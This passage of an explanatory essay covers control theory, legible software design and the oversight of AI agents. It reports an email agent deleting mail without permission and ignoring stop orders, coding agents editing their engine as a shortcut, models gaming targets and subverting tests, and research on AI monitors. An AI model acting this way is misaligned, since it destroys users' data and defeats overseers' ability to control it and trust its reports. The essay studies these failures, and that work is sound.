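The law applies only if no outcome repeats within a column, so that under any fixed response, different disturbances have different results. Many systems absorb some disturbances by themselves. A room with thick walls, for example, may be the same temperature after a cold night as after a mild one. If an outcome can appear up to *k* times in a column, the minimum falls to *r*/(*kc*), so with *k* = 4, two responses might be enough for all eight disturbances. Principia Cybernetica Web's *The Law of Requisite Variety* warns that people often quote the law without this allowance. Its counterexample is a bacterium that can only increase or decrease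 its random movements, yet usually finds food and avoids poisons in a complicated environment.

Responses count only if they have different effects. Summer Yue sent her email agent three orders to stop, but none of them stopped it. The operator also has to know when to use each response. If a control panel has eight commands but its display shows only "normal" or "alarm", an operator who relies on the display can vary their response in only two ways, and the minimum number of outcomes is again four. As Ashby put it, a regulator's capacity to regulate cannot exceed its capacity as a channel of communication.

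The four properties help an operator choose the right response but do not ensure that one exists. An operator can therefore have an adequate model of a system and still be unable to control it. For example, a bus passenger with a clear view of the road and the controls may understand that the bus is about to miss a turn but can do nothing about it.

### What the good regulator theorem proves

Ashby's law also does not show that an operator needs a model, since a card listing the right response to each disturbance would satisfy it. Ashby and Roger Conant, an engineer at the University of Illinois, argued for that stronger claim in *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model of That System* (1970). They concluded that anyone who wants to regulate a system well must build a model of it, and that the brain must therefore learn by forming models of its surroundings.

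In their theorem, the state of the system, *S*, and the regulator's response, *R*, together determine an outcome, *Z*. Each state occurs with a fixed probability. The best regulator is the one that makes the outcome most predictable, which they measure by its entropy:

*H*(*Z*) = −Σ *p*(*z*) log *p*(*z*).

Conant and Ashby proved that the simplest of the best regulators always gives the same response in the same state, so *R* = *h*(*S*) for some function *h*. Suppose that in one state a regulator sometimes brings about outcome *z*<sub>1</sub> and sometimes *z*<sub>2</sub>. If it switched entirely to whichever of the two is more common overall, the outcome probabilities would become more uneven and their entropy would fall, so the original regulator cannot have been the best. All the responses that a best regulator uses in a given state must therefore lead to the same outcome, so it can use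 just one of them without raising the entropy.

This is much less than the paper's title suggests. The "model" is just the function *h*, and a regulator that ignores the state and always does the same thing also has such a function. Low entropy also doesn't guarantee success. An email agent that empties the inbox every time is a perfect regulator by this measure, because the outcome never varies. Conant and Ashby noted that some of the best regulators are not models, and described those as unnecessarily complex. *A Straightforward Explanation of the Good Regulator Theorem* (Harwood, 2024) reports that more than 1,700 works have cited Conant and Ashby's paper, although people disagree about whether it shows what it claims to.

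John Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher, calls its title and summary perhaps the most misleading he has seen on a mathematics paper. In *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem* (2021), he points out that the proof assumes the regulator already knows the system's state, so it has nothing to work out. He then gives four conditions under which a regulator really must store a model. A shift change at a power plant can illustrate them. The outgoing operator studies the day's readings and leaves a note. The incoming operator sees only the note and whatever happens next, and has to act on those. The conditions are:

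- the decisions are the best possible given the information;
- the information arrives in at least two batches, so someone has to keep the first until the second arrives;
- the note is as short as it can be without making any decision worse;
- whenever two sets of readings justify different beliefs about the plant, something could happen later that would call for different actions under each.

If two sets of readings justify the same beliefs, the same actions are best, so the shortest note would not distinguish them. If they justify different beliefs, some later event will require different actions, so the notes must differ. The note therefore has to contain the probability of each possible state of the plant, given the readings, and nothing else about them, so it deserves to be called a model. Real operators do not make perfect decisions or write the shortest possible notes, but the result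 explains why they need a fuller model when they cannot foresee what they will face.

Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025), in *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents*, take a different approach and prove a result that covers every good regulator. They consider an agent and its environment together and mark some of their joint states as good. For a thermostat, the good states might be those in which the room is between 19 and 25 °C. The agent is a good regulator if there is a set of good joint states that the pair never leaves once inside. An observer can then treat each state of the agent as a belief that the environment is in one of the states paired with it in that set. They prove that these beliefs change consistently, meaning that whatever the agent does and senses, its new belief never excludes a possibility that its old belief and the new evidence allow.

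However, the model may be trivial. A doorstop is a good regulator because it holds a door open, and an observer can interpret it as believing that the door is in an acceptable position. The doorstop has only one state, so this belief can never change, unlike the beliefs of a detective who uses evidence to eliminate suspects one at a time. Virgo and colleagues conclude that their theorem, unlike Conant and Ashby's, gives designers no reason to start by building a model.

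The first premise is therefore true only in a modest form. If two situations call for different commands, the operator needs a way to tell them apart. If the difference depends on an earlier event, the operator has to remember that event or the system has to display it.

### The smallest adequate model

Sébastien Combéfis and Charles Pecheur, computer scientists at the Université catholique de Louvain in Belgium, developed a way to calculate how much an operator needs to tell apart. Like Degani and Heymann, they describe the system and the operator's model as state machines and run them together. They divide the visible events into commands, which the operator gives, and observations, which the system produces by itself. In *A Bisimulation-Based Approach to the Analysis of Human-Computer Interaction* (2009), they say that a model allows full control if two conditions hold after every sequence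 of events:

- the commands available in the model are exactly those available on the system;
- the model includes every observation that the system could produce next.

The model may also include observations that never occur. Waiting for a warning that does not appear is usually harmless, but an operator who tries a command the system will not accept, or does not know about one it will, is not fully in control.

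Their first example is the semi-automatic transmission of a large vehicle. It has eight states: three gears in the low range, two in the medium range and three in the high range. The driver changes range with a lever. Within a range, the transmission changes gear automatically, and the driver can hear it do so. Pushing the lever up from the first or second low gear selects the medium range, but pushing it up from the third low gear selects the high range. A driver who thinks only in terms of low, medium and high cannot predict which range the lever will select.

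To find the smallest model that allows full control, Combéfis and Pecheur merge states that the operator can treat alike. The procedure starts by grouping states that accept the same commands, which here produces the three ranges. It then splits any group in which the same event leads to different groups:

1. Pushing the lever up from the third low gear leads to a different range than it does from the other two, so the third gear needs its own group.
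2. An automatic upshift from the second low gear now leads to that new group, while an upshift from the first does not, so those two gears must also separate.
3. Nothing else needs splitting.

The result has five states. A driver can ignore gears in the medium and high ranges but must keep track of them in the low range, or have an indicator that does so.

For some systems, no model allows full control. *Learning Safe Interactions and Full-Control* (Maudoux, Pecheur and Combéfis, 2017) gives the example of a device that normally turns on and off but can enter, without any sign, a state in which the user has to unplug it before it will start again. After turning it on, even a fully trained user can't know whether the "off" command is available. Uncertainty is acceptable if it makes no difference to the operator's commands, or if a later observation resolves it in time. In *A Formal Framework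 for the Analysis of Human-Machine Interactions* (2013), Combéfis calls this condition full-control determinism and shows that any system that meets it has a suitable model.

Combéfis and Pecheur also modelled an air conditioner from its user manual, allowing five settings each for temperature and humidity. Their description had 154 states and 885 transitions, and merging reduced it to 27 states and 150 transitions. The user can ignore the fan speed, the swing of the air vents and whether the machine is currently cooling, because none of these affects which commands are available. The model has to keep the temperature setting, because the "up" and "down" commands are not available at every temperature. If the machine instead accepted those commands at any setting and did nothing at the limit, merging would remove the temperature from the model too.

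That change shows how a small design decision can reduce what people have to learn. It also exposes a weakness in full control as a standard, because full control covers the commands but not the purpose of giving them. Someone using the smaller model would never be surprised by a button but would not know what temperature they had set, which is what most people mainly want to know about an air conditioner. As a partial remedy, Combéfis and Pecheur suggest giving different mode labels to states the user must tell apart and never merging states with different labels, though someone who understands the task still has to choose the labels.

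The savings can be larger in more complicated systems. *State Event Models for the Formal Analysis of Human-Machine Interactions* (Combéfis, Giannakopoulou and Pecheur, 2014) applied the method to a NASA model of part of the Boeing 777 autopilot. One portion shrank from 7,680 states to 25. For the part that handles airspeed, the method produced no model, and the sequence of events on which it failed revealed a possible mode confusion. The full autopilot model was too large for the method, so these results do not show how much a pilot would have to know about the whole autopilot.

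### Learning a system in parts

Even a minimal model may be too much to learn at once. Maudoux, Combéfis and Pecheur (2015), in *Tasks Decomposition of System Models for Human-Machine Interaction Analysis*, observe that a full-control model guarantees control only when the operator has learned all of it. A new employee would be useless until then, and some systems may be too large for any one person to learn.

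Their solution is to split the model into units that are each safe to use on their own. They relax the first condition of full control so that an operator need not know every command but must still expect every observation that could follow from the commands they use. Someone who never makes calls from their desk phone must still know that it may ring. A trainee who has learned to start a reactor must expect the pressure warnings that can follow but need not know how to respond to them, so the relaxed condition does not ensure that the reactor is safe.

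Maudoux and colleagues also define what a person knows after learning two units. Suppose one unit teaches that an operator can start and stop the reactor repeatedly, and another teaches that the operator can raise the control rods any number of times after starting it. The procedure overlays the two units' state machines from their starting states and merges the states that the same events reach. In the combined model, the operator can start the reactor, raise the rods, stop the reactor, start it again and raise the rods again, a sequence that neither unit covers alone. Without such merging, they note, a person would be like someone who had learned addition and multiplication but could not use both in one calculation.

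An operator can put off learning a system's commands, but needs to know from the start what the system may do by itself. A beginner using an AI agent with access to their email, calendar and bank account would therefore have a lot to learn first, since the agent can act on any of them without a new command. If the agent could only read email and propose changes, the beginner would have much less to learn.

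### Control without all four properties

The second premise, that operators cannot form an adequate model without the four properties, is too strong if it means that the whole system must have them. An owner who wants only to end an agent's program does not need to predict what the language model will do. A mental model with two states, "running" and "stopped", is enough if one command reliably ends the program from any state and the display accurately shows that it has ended, even if the owner does not understand the rest of the system.

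Causal feedback is not always necessary either. A person could learn a simple system from an accurate manual, although they would need feedback to discover that a manual was wrong. Participants in the sugar factory experiments gained some control without being able to state the rule they were using. Transitions can also involve chance. Ashby describes a metronome with a 1% chance of sticking each time it swings right. Nobody can predict when it will stick, but the odds are constant, so its owner can plan for it.

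The second premise is right that the properties matter wherever the task depends on a distinction. When an owner allows an agent to delete mail, one such distinction is whether the agent is still waiting for approval. Even a stop command that works perfectly will not restore mail the agent deleted before the owner noticed.

### The Game of Life

The most serious objection to the argument is that a system can have all four properties and still be unpredictable. The mathematician John Conway devised one in 1970, the Game of Life. It runs on an unlimited grid of square cells, each of which is either live or dead and has eight neighbours. At every step, all the cells follow the same rule:

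- a live cell with two or three live neighbours stays live;
- a dead cell with exactly three live neighbours becomes live;
- every other cell is dead at the next step.

Cells are stable primitives, since each keeps its position and always follows the same rule. The whole state is visible on the grid. The transitions are deterministic, and a child can learn them in a few minutes. Feedback is as good as it could be, because anyone can change one cell, run both versions side by side, and know that every difference comes from that cell.

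Some patterns in the Game of Life are easy to predict. A row of three live cells flips between horizontal and vertical forever, and a five-cell pattern called a glider moves one cell diagonally every four steps. But another five-cell pattern, the R-pentomino, grows and changes for 1,103 steps before it settles into a scatter of simple objects, and nothing about its shape suggests this. People have built patterns in the game that work as computers, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no procedure can determine for every computer program whether it will ever halt, so no procedure can determine for every starting pattern whether it will eventually die out. If a pattern does die out, the operator can discover this by running the game, but if it is still alive after a million steps, the operator may still not know whether it ever will.

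This problem differs from the one with transistors and neural networks, where people may lose track of how the parts combine. Here, the obstacle would remain even for an operator with unlimited patience and perfect attention. It also arises outside mathematical games. In *Requisite Complexity*, a modern introduction to Conant and Ashby's paper, Crutchfield cites chaos and self-organisation as examples of why complex systems remain inherently difficult to predict and design.

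A defender of the argument could reply that the Game of Life lacks defined transitions in the relevant sense, because an operator cannot predict its changes over the period the task requires. This reply would save the conclusion, but it would make the property harder to check. Designers can find out whether a system has definite rules by examining it, but whether an operator can foresee the consequences a thousand steps later also depends on the starting state and the task, and sometimes nobody can determine this in advance.

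A better reply is that control often does not require long-range prediction. Suppose an operator only has to keep a pattern within a fenced area and may erase cells after every step. They can look one step ahead and erase whatever is about to cross the fence, without ever knowing what the pattern would have done by itself. Similarly, the thermostat on Ashby's water bath cannot predict that someone will put a cold flask in the water, so it adds heat only after the temperature begins to drop. Ashby points out that such a regulator can never be perfect, because it detects a disturbance only from the error that the disturbance causes, and so has to allow small errors to prevent large ones.

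The four properties can therefore be enough when the operator has effective commands and can correct small errors before they become serious. They are not enough when even the first error is unacceptable, as when an agent sends a confidential file to the wrong person. For those tasks, the operator needs to foresee the result or try the action on a copy first, or the designer has to rule out the error. People who build computers in the Game of Life mostly rule out errors by design, using gliders and other patterns whose behaviour they know and arranging them to meet only in ways already tested.

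### What simplification can destroy

Restricting a system to its predictable parts makes it easier to control, but designers may remove parts that were useful. James C. Scott, a political scientist at Yale, collected examples of this in *Seeing Like a State* (1998), which helped popularise the word "legibility". One example is the scientific forestry that began in Prussia and Saxony in the late eighteenth century. Officials wanted to know how much timber a forest would yield. The trees in mixed woodland were hard to count, so foresters cleared it and planted rows of same-age trees of a single species, often Norway spruce. An official could then estimate the yield from a table, and relatively unskilled workers could manage the trees.

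The first generation of trees grew very well, partly because they drew on soil the old forest had built up. They took decades to mature, so the method seemed at first to work. The second generation grew noticeably worse. Clearing the undergrowth and dead wood had removed the plants, insects and fungi that kept the soil fertile, and trees of one species and age were more vulnerable to storms and pests. Local people had also lost grazing, firewood and medicinal plants, none of which had appeared in the officials' records.

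The foresters changed the forest to match their simplified model, and the undergrowth was lost, whereas an air conditioner's fan keeps working when its user forgets about it. Scott accepted some legibility, acknowledging that governments need simplified records even to vaccinate a population. His strongest criticism was of large schemes whose planners could impose them on people who could not resist. Engineers who design a new machine have no existing system to destroy. The warning applies more directly when they automate work that people already do, such as a hospital's record-keeping, because staff may rely on informal notes that fit none of the new system's categories.

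Combéfis and Pecheur's procedure cannot prevent this kind of mistake. It preserves every distinction that affects the commands and events in the analyst's description of the system, but it cannot recover anything the analyst left out. If the description of a forest had covered only planting, felling and the volume of timber, the procedure could have produced a minimal model that omitted the soil and still gave the forester full control of all three.

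## Building legibility into software

Unlike power plant designers, who cannot change how water boils, software designers choose nearly all of a program's parts and rules. Even so, most software is hard to read while it runs. One reason is that programmers usually spread the code for a single feature across many modules. A "share" button on a social network, for example, relies on code for posting, notifying people and checking who is logged in. Daniel Jackson calls this "feature fragmentation" in *MIT researchers propose a new model for legible, modular software*, an article from his department, MIT EECS. He says that anyone who wants to understand sharing has to hunt for it in three or four places.

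Programs also rarely record why they did something. Suppose Ana's comment disappears from a blog because a moderator rejected the post she had commented on. In a conventional program, the code for deleting posts might call the code for deleting comments. The log may include the time of the deletion, but it will include the moderator's decision only if a programmer thought to record it.

### Rules between concepts

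Meng and Jackson address both problems by restricting how the parts of a program may connect. Their concepts never call one another, so separate rules called synchronizations make all the connections. Each rule has a "when" part, which lists the actions that trigger it, and a "then" part, which lists the actions that follow. Some also have a "where" part, which can look up facts in the app's current state.

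The rule that removed Ana's comment could be this one, from Jackson and Meng's *synchronization* (2026), a set of slides:

```
when   Posting.deleted (p)
where  Commenting.target (c, p)
then   Commenting.delete (c)
```

Deleting a post, *p*, triggers the rule. The second line finds every comment *c* on that post, and the app carries out the third line once for each comment, so deleting a post with 40 comments causes 40 further deletions. The rule applies whether the author deletes the post or a moderator rejects it, so a programmer doesn't have to remember to delete the comments in each case.

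A team that wanted different behaviour could replace the rule without changing either concept. One alternative in the slides lets a user delete a post only if it has no comments. Requests from a user's browser also count as actions, so permission checks can be rules of the same kind.

### A record of causes

A program that Meng and Jackson call the synchronization engine runs the rules. It stores every action with its inputs and its result, even if the result was an error. Whenever a rule fires, the engine links the new action to the actions that triggered it and labels each link with the rule's name. Someone investigating Ana's missing comment could follow these links from the deleted comment to the deleted post, then to the moderator's rejection and the initial request, and see which rule was responsible at each step.

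The Whyline helped programmers answer similar questions by analysing a recording of one run. Here the record builds up while people use the app. The record contains only what happened, but the rules help answer "why didn't" questions too. If Ana received no notification, a developer can list the rules that send notifications and check which of their conditions failed.

Several people may use the app at once, so the engine also has to keep their actions apart. It gives all the actions that come from one request the same token, and a rule can combine only actions that share a token. An error in one person's registration therefore can't trigger a reply to someone else. After a crash, the engine also uses the links to find out which rules have already fired, so that it doesn't fire them again when it resumes.

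### The blogging platform

Meng and Jackson tested the approach on RealWorld, a benchmark for which developers have built more than 100 versions of the same blogging platform, with articles, comments, tags, favourites and followers. The researchers first wrote the server side by hand to confirm that it could pass the benchmark's automated tests, then had a language model generate a second version.

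For each concept, the model wrote a specification from a brief prompt and then code from the specification, without seeing any other concept. Almost all of these steps worked the first time. When the model added an unneeded reset feature to the Password concept, the researchers deleted two actions and one piece of state from the specification and regenerated the code.

The synchronizations took more attempts. Failed tests showed that some were missing, and the researchers' own checks found that no rule limited deleting a comment to its author, a gap the benchmark's tests do not cover. Such a gap is hard to notice by reading, because every rule that is present can be correct and the reader has to think of the one that is missing.

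Meng and Jackson also examined three of the existing versions. Most RealWorld programs have three layers: one interprets web requests, one makes decisions and one stores data. Each layer has separate modules for articles, users, tags and so on. By convention, a module calls only the layer below it and keeps to its own subject. The three programs often broke these rules:

- In all three, the module that makes decisions about articles reached into the stored data for users.
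- One program bypassed the storage layer and went straight to the database.
- None had a storage module for favourites, so the code for them ended up under users or articles, and in two of the programs under both.

In Meng and Jackson's version, favourites and tags each have their own concept. Three programs out of more than 100 can illustrate the problem but can't show how common it is, and the researchers say they have not yet made a systematic comparison.

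### The registration bug

One bug in the new version affected people who tried to register with an unacceptable password. When they tried again with an acceptable one, the app showed an error saying that the user already existed. The developers looked up an affected request in the engine's record and found the actions that had followed from it and the rules that had caused them. They gave those rules to a language model with a description of the problem.

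The model found that one rule created the user before another tried to set the password, so the user remained even if the password failed. It proposed checking the password first. The fix changed the rule that created the user and added two others, one to run the check and one to report a failure. The rest of the registration process worked as before.

The fault was in the order of the two original rules, each of which was fine by itself. The record helped by bringing the relevant rules together, but it contained only part of the explanation. The second attempt failed because of a user that the first attempt had created, and the two attempts were separate requests. The engine links an action to whatever triggered it, not to earlier actions that changed the state it depends on. The developers supplied the connection between the two attempts when they described the problem.

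Jackson's original version of synchronizations would probably have prevented this bug, because it undid the whole sequence if any action failed. He and Meng dropped that feature partly because an app would have had to delay notifications and similar effects until everything else had succeeded.

### Reading and writing the rules

Meng and Jackson acknowledge that splitting behaviour into such small rules makes it harder to follow a whole series of actions at a glance. Their paper lists six rules for registration alone, and the fix brought the total to eight.

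They did not test whether people understand these programs better than ordinary ones. The nearest evidence comes from home automation, where people write rules such as "if it rains, close the windows". In two user studies, *Supporting mental model accuracy in trigger-action programming* (Huang and Cakmak, 2015) found that people interpreted such rules inconsistently and made mistakes when writing them. The paper focused on a distinction that rule systems often neglect, between events (it starts to rain) and states (it is raining). Synchronizations may avoid some of this confusion because they put events under "when" and states under "where".

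The timing of these rules can still be unclear. *Verified LLM-Driven Synthesis for Concept Design* (Cunha, 2026) gives them an exact mathematical meaning so that a program can check them. In Cunha's version, the "where" part of a rule refers to the state just before the triggering action takes effect. But Meng and Jackson's rule for answering a registration request has to read the new user's name from the state afterwards. The difference matters for a rule that notifies users when their posts are deleted, because once a post is gone, the app may no longer know who wrote it.

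Cunha also wrote the rules for 12 designs by hand, across three small apps, and got the rules right on the first attempt for only three. Those three designs needed two or three rules each, while the other nine needed four to eleven. The designs with more rules were also harder in other ways, and this is one person's experience. However, Cunha is an expert who has worked on the method with Meng and Jackson, so beginners would probably do no better without a checker.

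*Making Software Meaningful* (Meng, Namazov and colleagues, 2026) describes a university course whose students completed about 80 individual and 20 team projects in this style. Some students let commercial coding agents work on their projects, and the agents sometimes modified the engine itself as a shortcut. These changes were easy to detect because the students' work belonged in just two folders. The course is good evidence that students can build substantial apps this way, but it had no comparison group, so it does not show whether they understood these apps better than they would have understood conventional ones.

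### Logs, metrics and traces

Few companies will rewrite their existing software around concepts, but they can add instruments to it. OpenTelemetry is an open-source framework for doing this, and OpenTelemetry's *Documentation* lists more than 90 vendors that support it. OpenTelemetry's *Observability primer* describes three main kinds of record. A log is a series of messages with timestamps, a metric is a number that summarises activity over a period, and a distributed trace follows one request through all the services that handle it. For Ana's missing comment, an operator might find:

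| Record | What it might show |
|---|---|
| Metric | The app deleted far more comments than usual just after 14:00 |
| Log | One service deleted Ana's comment at 14:02 |
| Distributed trace | The deletion was a step in handling a moderator's request to reject a post |
| Provenance from a synchronization engine | The deletion followed from the rejection through two named rules |

The first three mainly help an operator work out a system's state. Traces also give some information about causes, because they show which step called which. But an operator usually has to read the code to learn what condition led from one step to the next.

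OpenTelemetry defines observability as the ability to understand a system from outside by asking questions about it, without knowing its inner workings, but in Kalman's theory the observer has to know the system's equations. OpenTelemetry considers an app well instrumented if its developers can troubleshoot a problem without adding instrumentation. They may not know whether the app meets this standard until something goes wrong. Kalman's test can show in advance whether a system is observable, but it requires equations that a typical web service does not have.

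### Records that can be replayed

In a design called event sourcing, a program adds every change to a permanent list and calculates its current state from that list. The program needs the list to run, whereas an app can usually run without its telemetry. If a bank account starts at zero and its list contains a deposit of 100, a withdrawal of 30 and a deposit of 50, the balance is 120. Replaying only the first two entries gives the earlier balance of 70.

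An operator can use such a list to find the exact change after which something went wrong. They can also replay the history on a copy with one event removed to see what difference it makes, which they could never do on the live system. The replay shows what the program would have done without that event, but not what people would have done. If Ana's comment is removed, for example, the replies to it stay on the list, even though nobody would have written them.

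The order of events alone also does not show which caused which. Meng and colleagues combine the two kinds of record by adding provenance links to a log that can rebuild the state of every concept. The log includes each action's result as well as the request for it, so a step with a random result has the same result when replayed. They argue that ordinary event records grow harder to read over time because other programs need more and more data in each entry. Their own entries describe actions that users recognise, such as posting a comment. The argument is plausible, but they give no measurements.

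### Declared target states

Another established practice is to let operators declare the state they want, which makes transitions easier to predict. In Kubernetes, an open-source system for running programs across many computers, an operator can declare a target such as three running copies of a web server. Kubernetes repeatedly compares the target with what is running and corrects any difference. If one copy crashes, it starts another. The operator can predict where the system will end up without knowing the steps it will take, and can read the target in a file.

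Kubernetes also corrects changes that the operator makes by hand. If the operator stops one of the three copies, Kubernetes starts a replacement, much as the automatic throttles in Sarter and Woods's simulator advanced again after a pilot pulled them back. A program with no target stays stopped. The same command can therefore have different effects on two programs that look alike, which may surprise an operator who does not know which one has a target.

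A target can also be met in ways its author would not have accepted. When one of Cunha's apps failed to process a message, it kept the message in a less protected area. The target was that no message there should have the label "sensitive". Cunha asked the language model GPT-5.5 three times to write synchronizations that would meet this target. All three sets passed an automatic check, which covered sequences of up to ten steps with at most three items of each type. But all three could leave sensitive data in the less protected area. Two met the target by removing the label, and the third by stopping anyone from adding it to a message that was already there.

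Given a minimal set of examples of acceptable and unacceptable sequences of actions, the model produced the intended design in all three runs for 10 of the 12 designs, compared with 8 when given written instructions. It sometimes took the examples too literally. In one design, labelling a failed message as sensitive was supposed to send all the other failed messages back for another try before the app erased the sensitive one. The example had two messages, and the model wrote a rule that worked only when there were exactly two. Cunha fixed this by adding an example with three.

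### Legible workflows for AI

Designers can build similar structures around a language model whose own workings nobody can read. Meng and colleagues have used synchronizations to govern agents that do research. Under one rule, an agent may commit a change to its code only after forming a hypothesis that supports the change. A reviewer can then match each step in the record to the rule that allowed it.

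Meng and colleagues tried this on three small projects. In one, the record showed that an agent training a language model kept returning to settings it had already explored. In another, an agent made a simulation faster, but the record showed that the agent's explanation could not account for the improvement. They do not report a comparison with agents working without such rules. The rules can ensure that a hypothesis comes before a change, but they cannot establish that the hypothesis was the agent's real reason for the change.

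*Interpretable Context Methodology* (Van Clief and McDermott, 2026) proposes a simpler method of keeping the result of every stage of an AI workflow in a file that anyone can open. Each stage has a numbered folder containing a plain-text file with instructions on what the agent should read, do and write. To make an animated video, for example, the agent produces research notes, a script and then the code for the animation. After each stage, the operator can read and edit the result, and the next stage starts from the edited version. If only the script is bad, the operator can repeat that stage and keep the research.

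This lets people see the state between stages with very little overhead and correct a mistake before later stages build on it. The approach suits work that follows a fixed order and can pause for someone to review it. Van Clief and McDermott accept that it does not suit agents that have to respond to one another quickly, or services with many simultaneous users. They also acknowledge that an operator who dislikes a phrase in the final result cannot directly trace it to the instruction or file that caused it.

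The files show little about what happens within a stage. Even the list of files to read records only what the agent was told to read, not what it read. Similarly, the valve light at Three Mile Island showed only that the valve had been commanded to close, not whether it had closed.

The evidence for the method is informal and comes from conversations with members of an invitation-only community of 52 people, who probably like the approach more than most people would. Three members with no coding experience set up workflows and produced ten-minute videos, which suggests the format is easy to use. But Van Clief and McDermott have not compared the method with any other on the same task, so it is unclear whether it helps people catch more errors.

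Of 33 members who had used multi-stage workflows, 30 said they edited heavily at the first and last stages and lightly in between. Van Clief and McDermott think the middle stages need less correction because earlier decisions and style guides leave less room for mistakes. But people would report the same pattern if they had stopped reading the middle files carefully and found the errors at the end. The heavy editing at the last stage fits this explanation at least as well, because most of it consisted of finding where the result had departed from earlier decisions.

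## What AI agents show and hide

A single stage of an AI workflow can contain hundreds of steps that leave no file behind. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026) divides each pass through an agent's loop into planning how to make progress, acting with a tool and observing the outcome.

The language model produces only text, including plans and requests to use tools. An ordinary program called the harness carries out the requests and adds the results to the text that the model reads next. For example, if an email agent's model writes a request to find messages older than a year, the harness runs the search and adds the list of matches to that text.

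The agent's state therefore lies in several places:

| Where the state lies | In an email agent | What the owner can usually see |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions | "Ask before deleting", plus the developer's own standing instructions | Their own, but often not the developer's |
| Working text | The conversation, plans, tool calls and results that the model reads at each step | The recent part, and sometimes all of it |
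| Stored memory | A note that a certain address sends newsletters | All of it, if it is a text file and they know where to look |
| Files | A list of messages to keep, or a script for moving mail | The same |
| The outside world | The mailbox, and replies that have reached other people | Their own mailbox |
| Internal activity | The numbers the network computes as it reads and writes | Nothing, without special tools |

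### The four properties in an agent

Tool calls are an agent's most stable units. A call to archive message 4417 has a name, a specific target and the same effect each time, because ordinary software carries it out. But some tools can run any command on a computer, so the same tool name can cover both listing a folder and erasing it.

Plans written in prose are much less stable. A comment in Summer Yue's screenshot, which Willison reproduces, reads "Keep looping until we clear everything old". It doesn't specify how old a message must be, or whether clearing means archiving or deleting. The agent may also reword its plan on the next pass. An operator who approves the plan has not approved any particular set of calls unless the harness ties the plan to the calls that follow.

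A determined operator can observe much of an agent's state by opening its memory file and mailbox. The agent's working text is harder to follow, partly because the harness may shorten it without notice. Most operators cannot observe the agent's internal activity.

Transitions are only partly defined. The harness follows fixed rules, but the model computes a probability for each possible next piece of text, and the software usually picks one at random according to those probabilities. Small changes in the wording of a request can also change the result. Given the same inbox and request, an agent might archive a message on Monday and propose deleting it on Tuesday. Reid and colleagues therefore distinguish capability (success under given conditions) from reliability (success on repeated attempts). An agent that completes a task on 80% of attempts will complete it ten times in a row only about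 11% of the time, if the attempts are independent.

An operator can predict an agent's limits more easily than its choices. If none of its tools can send mail, the agent can't send any, whatever the model writes. But the limits have to cover what the tools can do, not just what they are called. The agent Ash, for example, had no tool for deleting email but could still wipe its local mail setup.

Causal feedback depends on the kind of work. Reid and colleagues point out that errors in programming surface quickly, which helps explain why agents are good at it. In law, a qualified practitioner has to judge the result, and in long-term planning, an early error can affect every later step. Suppose an email agent wrongly records in its memory file that an accountant's address sends newsletters. The error has no effect until the accountant writes three weeks later and the agent archives the message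 unread. That day's trace shows the agent correctly following its own note. To find the cause, the owner has to know which earlier step wrote the note. The harness can record that step. A synchronization engine could also identify the rule that caused a step, but the harness can't, because the model has no list of rules.

### How an instruction disappears

In compaction, the harness replaces older working text with a shorter summary. This removes most sentences, possibly including a short rule from the start of the conversation. The model then continues from the summary, which may give no sign that something is missing.

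In the post that Willison quotes, Yue blamed compaction. Her screenshot is consistent with this but does not prove it, because it shows her messages and the agent's commands but not the summary. Tom's Hardware suggests that the agent kept an imprecise version of the order.

Losing the instruction would explain why the agent started deleting, but not why it kept going after Yue ordered it to stop. She sent those orders after the compaction, so it had not removed them. Some harnesses hold new messages until the model finishes its current series of steps, which might be why the agent didn't stop.

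According to The Daily Star's *OpenClaw goes rogue on Meta exec, deletes emails without permission*, the agent had handled the executive's test inbox well for weeks before it deleted emails, and the problem had not shown up in that time.

A rule is safer in OpenClaw's memory file than in the working text. Tom's Hardware notes that the file survives compaction and that Yue's agent edited it after the incident. But the rule works only if the model follows it, and an agent that can write a rule in the file can also rewrite it. A rule enforced by the harness is more reliable. Reid and colleagues describe approval checkpoints, which a harness can use to limit what an agent does independently. If the harness holds every deletion until the owner approves it, losing the rule from the working text does no harm, as long as the owner does not approve requests out of habit.

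Readers of the story also suggested raising the limit on the working text, which would only postpone compaction, and having a second OpenClaw agent watch the first.

### Monitorability

Many organisations already use one AI system to monitor another. The monitor reads the agent's actions, its written reasoning or both. It might look for mistakes, unauthorised actions or a strategy that nobody approved, and it can block an action or alert a person. The *Technical primer* (2026) from the British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) defines monitorability as how well people can tell, from an AI system's behaviour, outputs and any other evidence, what it is doing and whether it is working as it should.

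Kalman's test concerns what a perfect calculator could recover from a display, but monitorability also depends on the reader. *Monitoring Monitorability*, by Guan, Wang and colleagues at OpenAI, defines monitorability as a monitor's ability to predict a specified property of an agent's actions, such as whether they are harmful. If a model accurately writes out its reasoning in French, a monitor that cannot read French will learn nothing from it.

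To measure monitorability, Guan and colleagues needed cases in which they already knew the answer. They used three kinds of test:

- They changed something in the model's situation and checked whether the monitor could tell that the change had affected its behaviour. In one test, they told the model that it would not be deployed if it showed advanced knowledge of cybersecurity.
- They set problems with only a few routes to the right answer, such as a mathematics problem that requires a particular theorem, and checked whether the monitor could find evidence of the route.
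- They set tasks whose outcome reveals what the model did. If a programming task is impossible but the program passes every test, the model must have subverted the tests.

They scored each monitor by multiplying two rates:

score = true positive rate × true negative rate.

Researchers can score a monitor that looks for a property, such as misbehavior, by multiplying two shares. The first is the share of cases with the property that the monitor flags, and the second is the share of cases without the property that it leaves alone. A monitor that flips a coin scores 0.25 on average, and one that flags everything scores 0. The score doesn't depend on how common the property is, so researchers can use it to compare models that misbehave at different rates.

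An operator still has to consider how common misbehaviour is. A monitor that correctly classifies 99% of harmful actions and 99% of harmless ones scores 0.98. If 100 of an agent's 10,000 actions are harmful, this monitor will catch 99 of them but also raise 99 false alarms, so half of its warnings will be wrong.

Monitors given only the agent's tool calls, their results and the final answer had middling scores. Monitors given only the written reasoning did significantly better, and those given everything generally did best. This makes sense because an agent can take the same action for different reasons. Deleting 200 messages looks the same whether or not the agent treats the deletion as approved, but the written reasoning may show whether it does.

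Longer reasoning was usually easier to monitor. A developer could therefore use a smaller model that reasons for longer. This could match a larger model's ability and be easier to monitor, but it would take more computation. Asking the model follow-up questions also helped when the monitor could read the reasoning behind the model's answers. Xu and colleagues similarly found that agents, when asked, could supply most of what they had left out of their reports.

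The monitor in most of these tests was another language model, GPT-5 Thinking. It can read thousands of lines without getting tired, so the scores are weak evidence of how well a person would do with the same traces.

### Written reasoning as evidence

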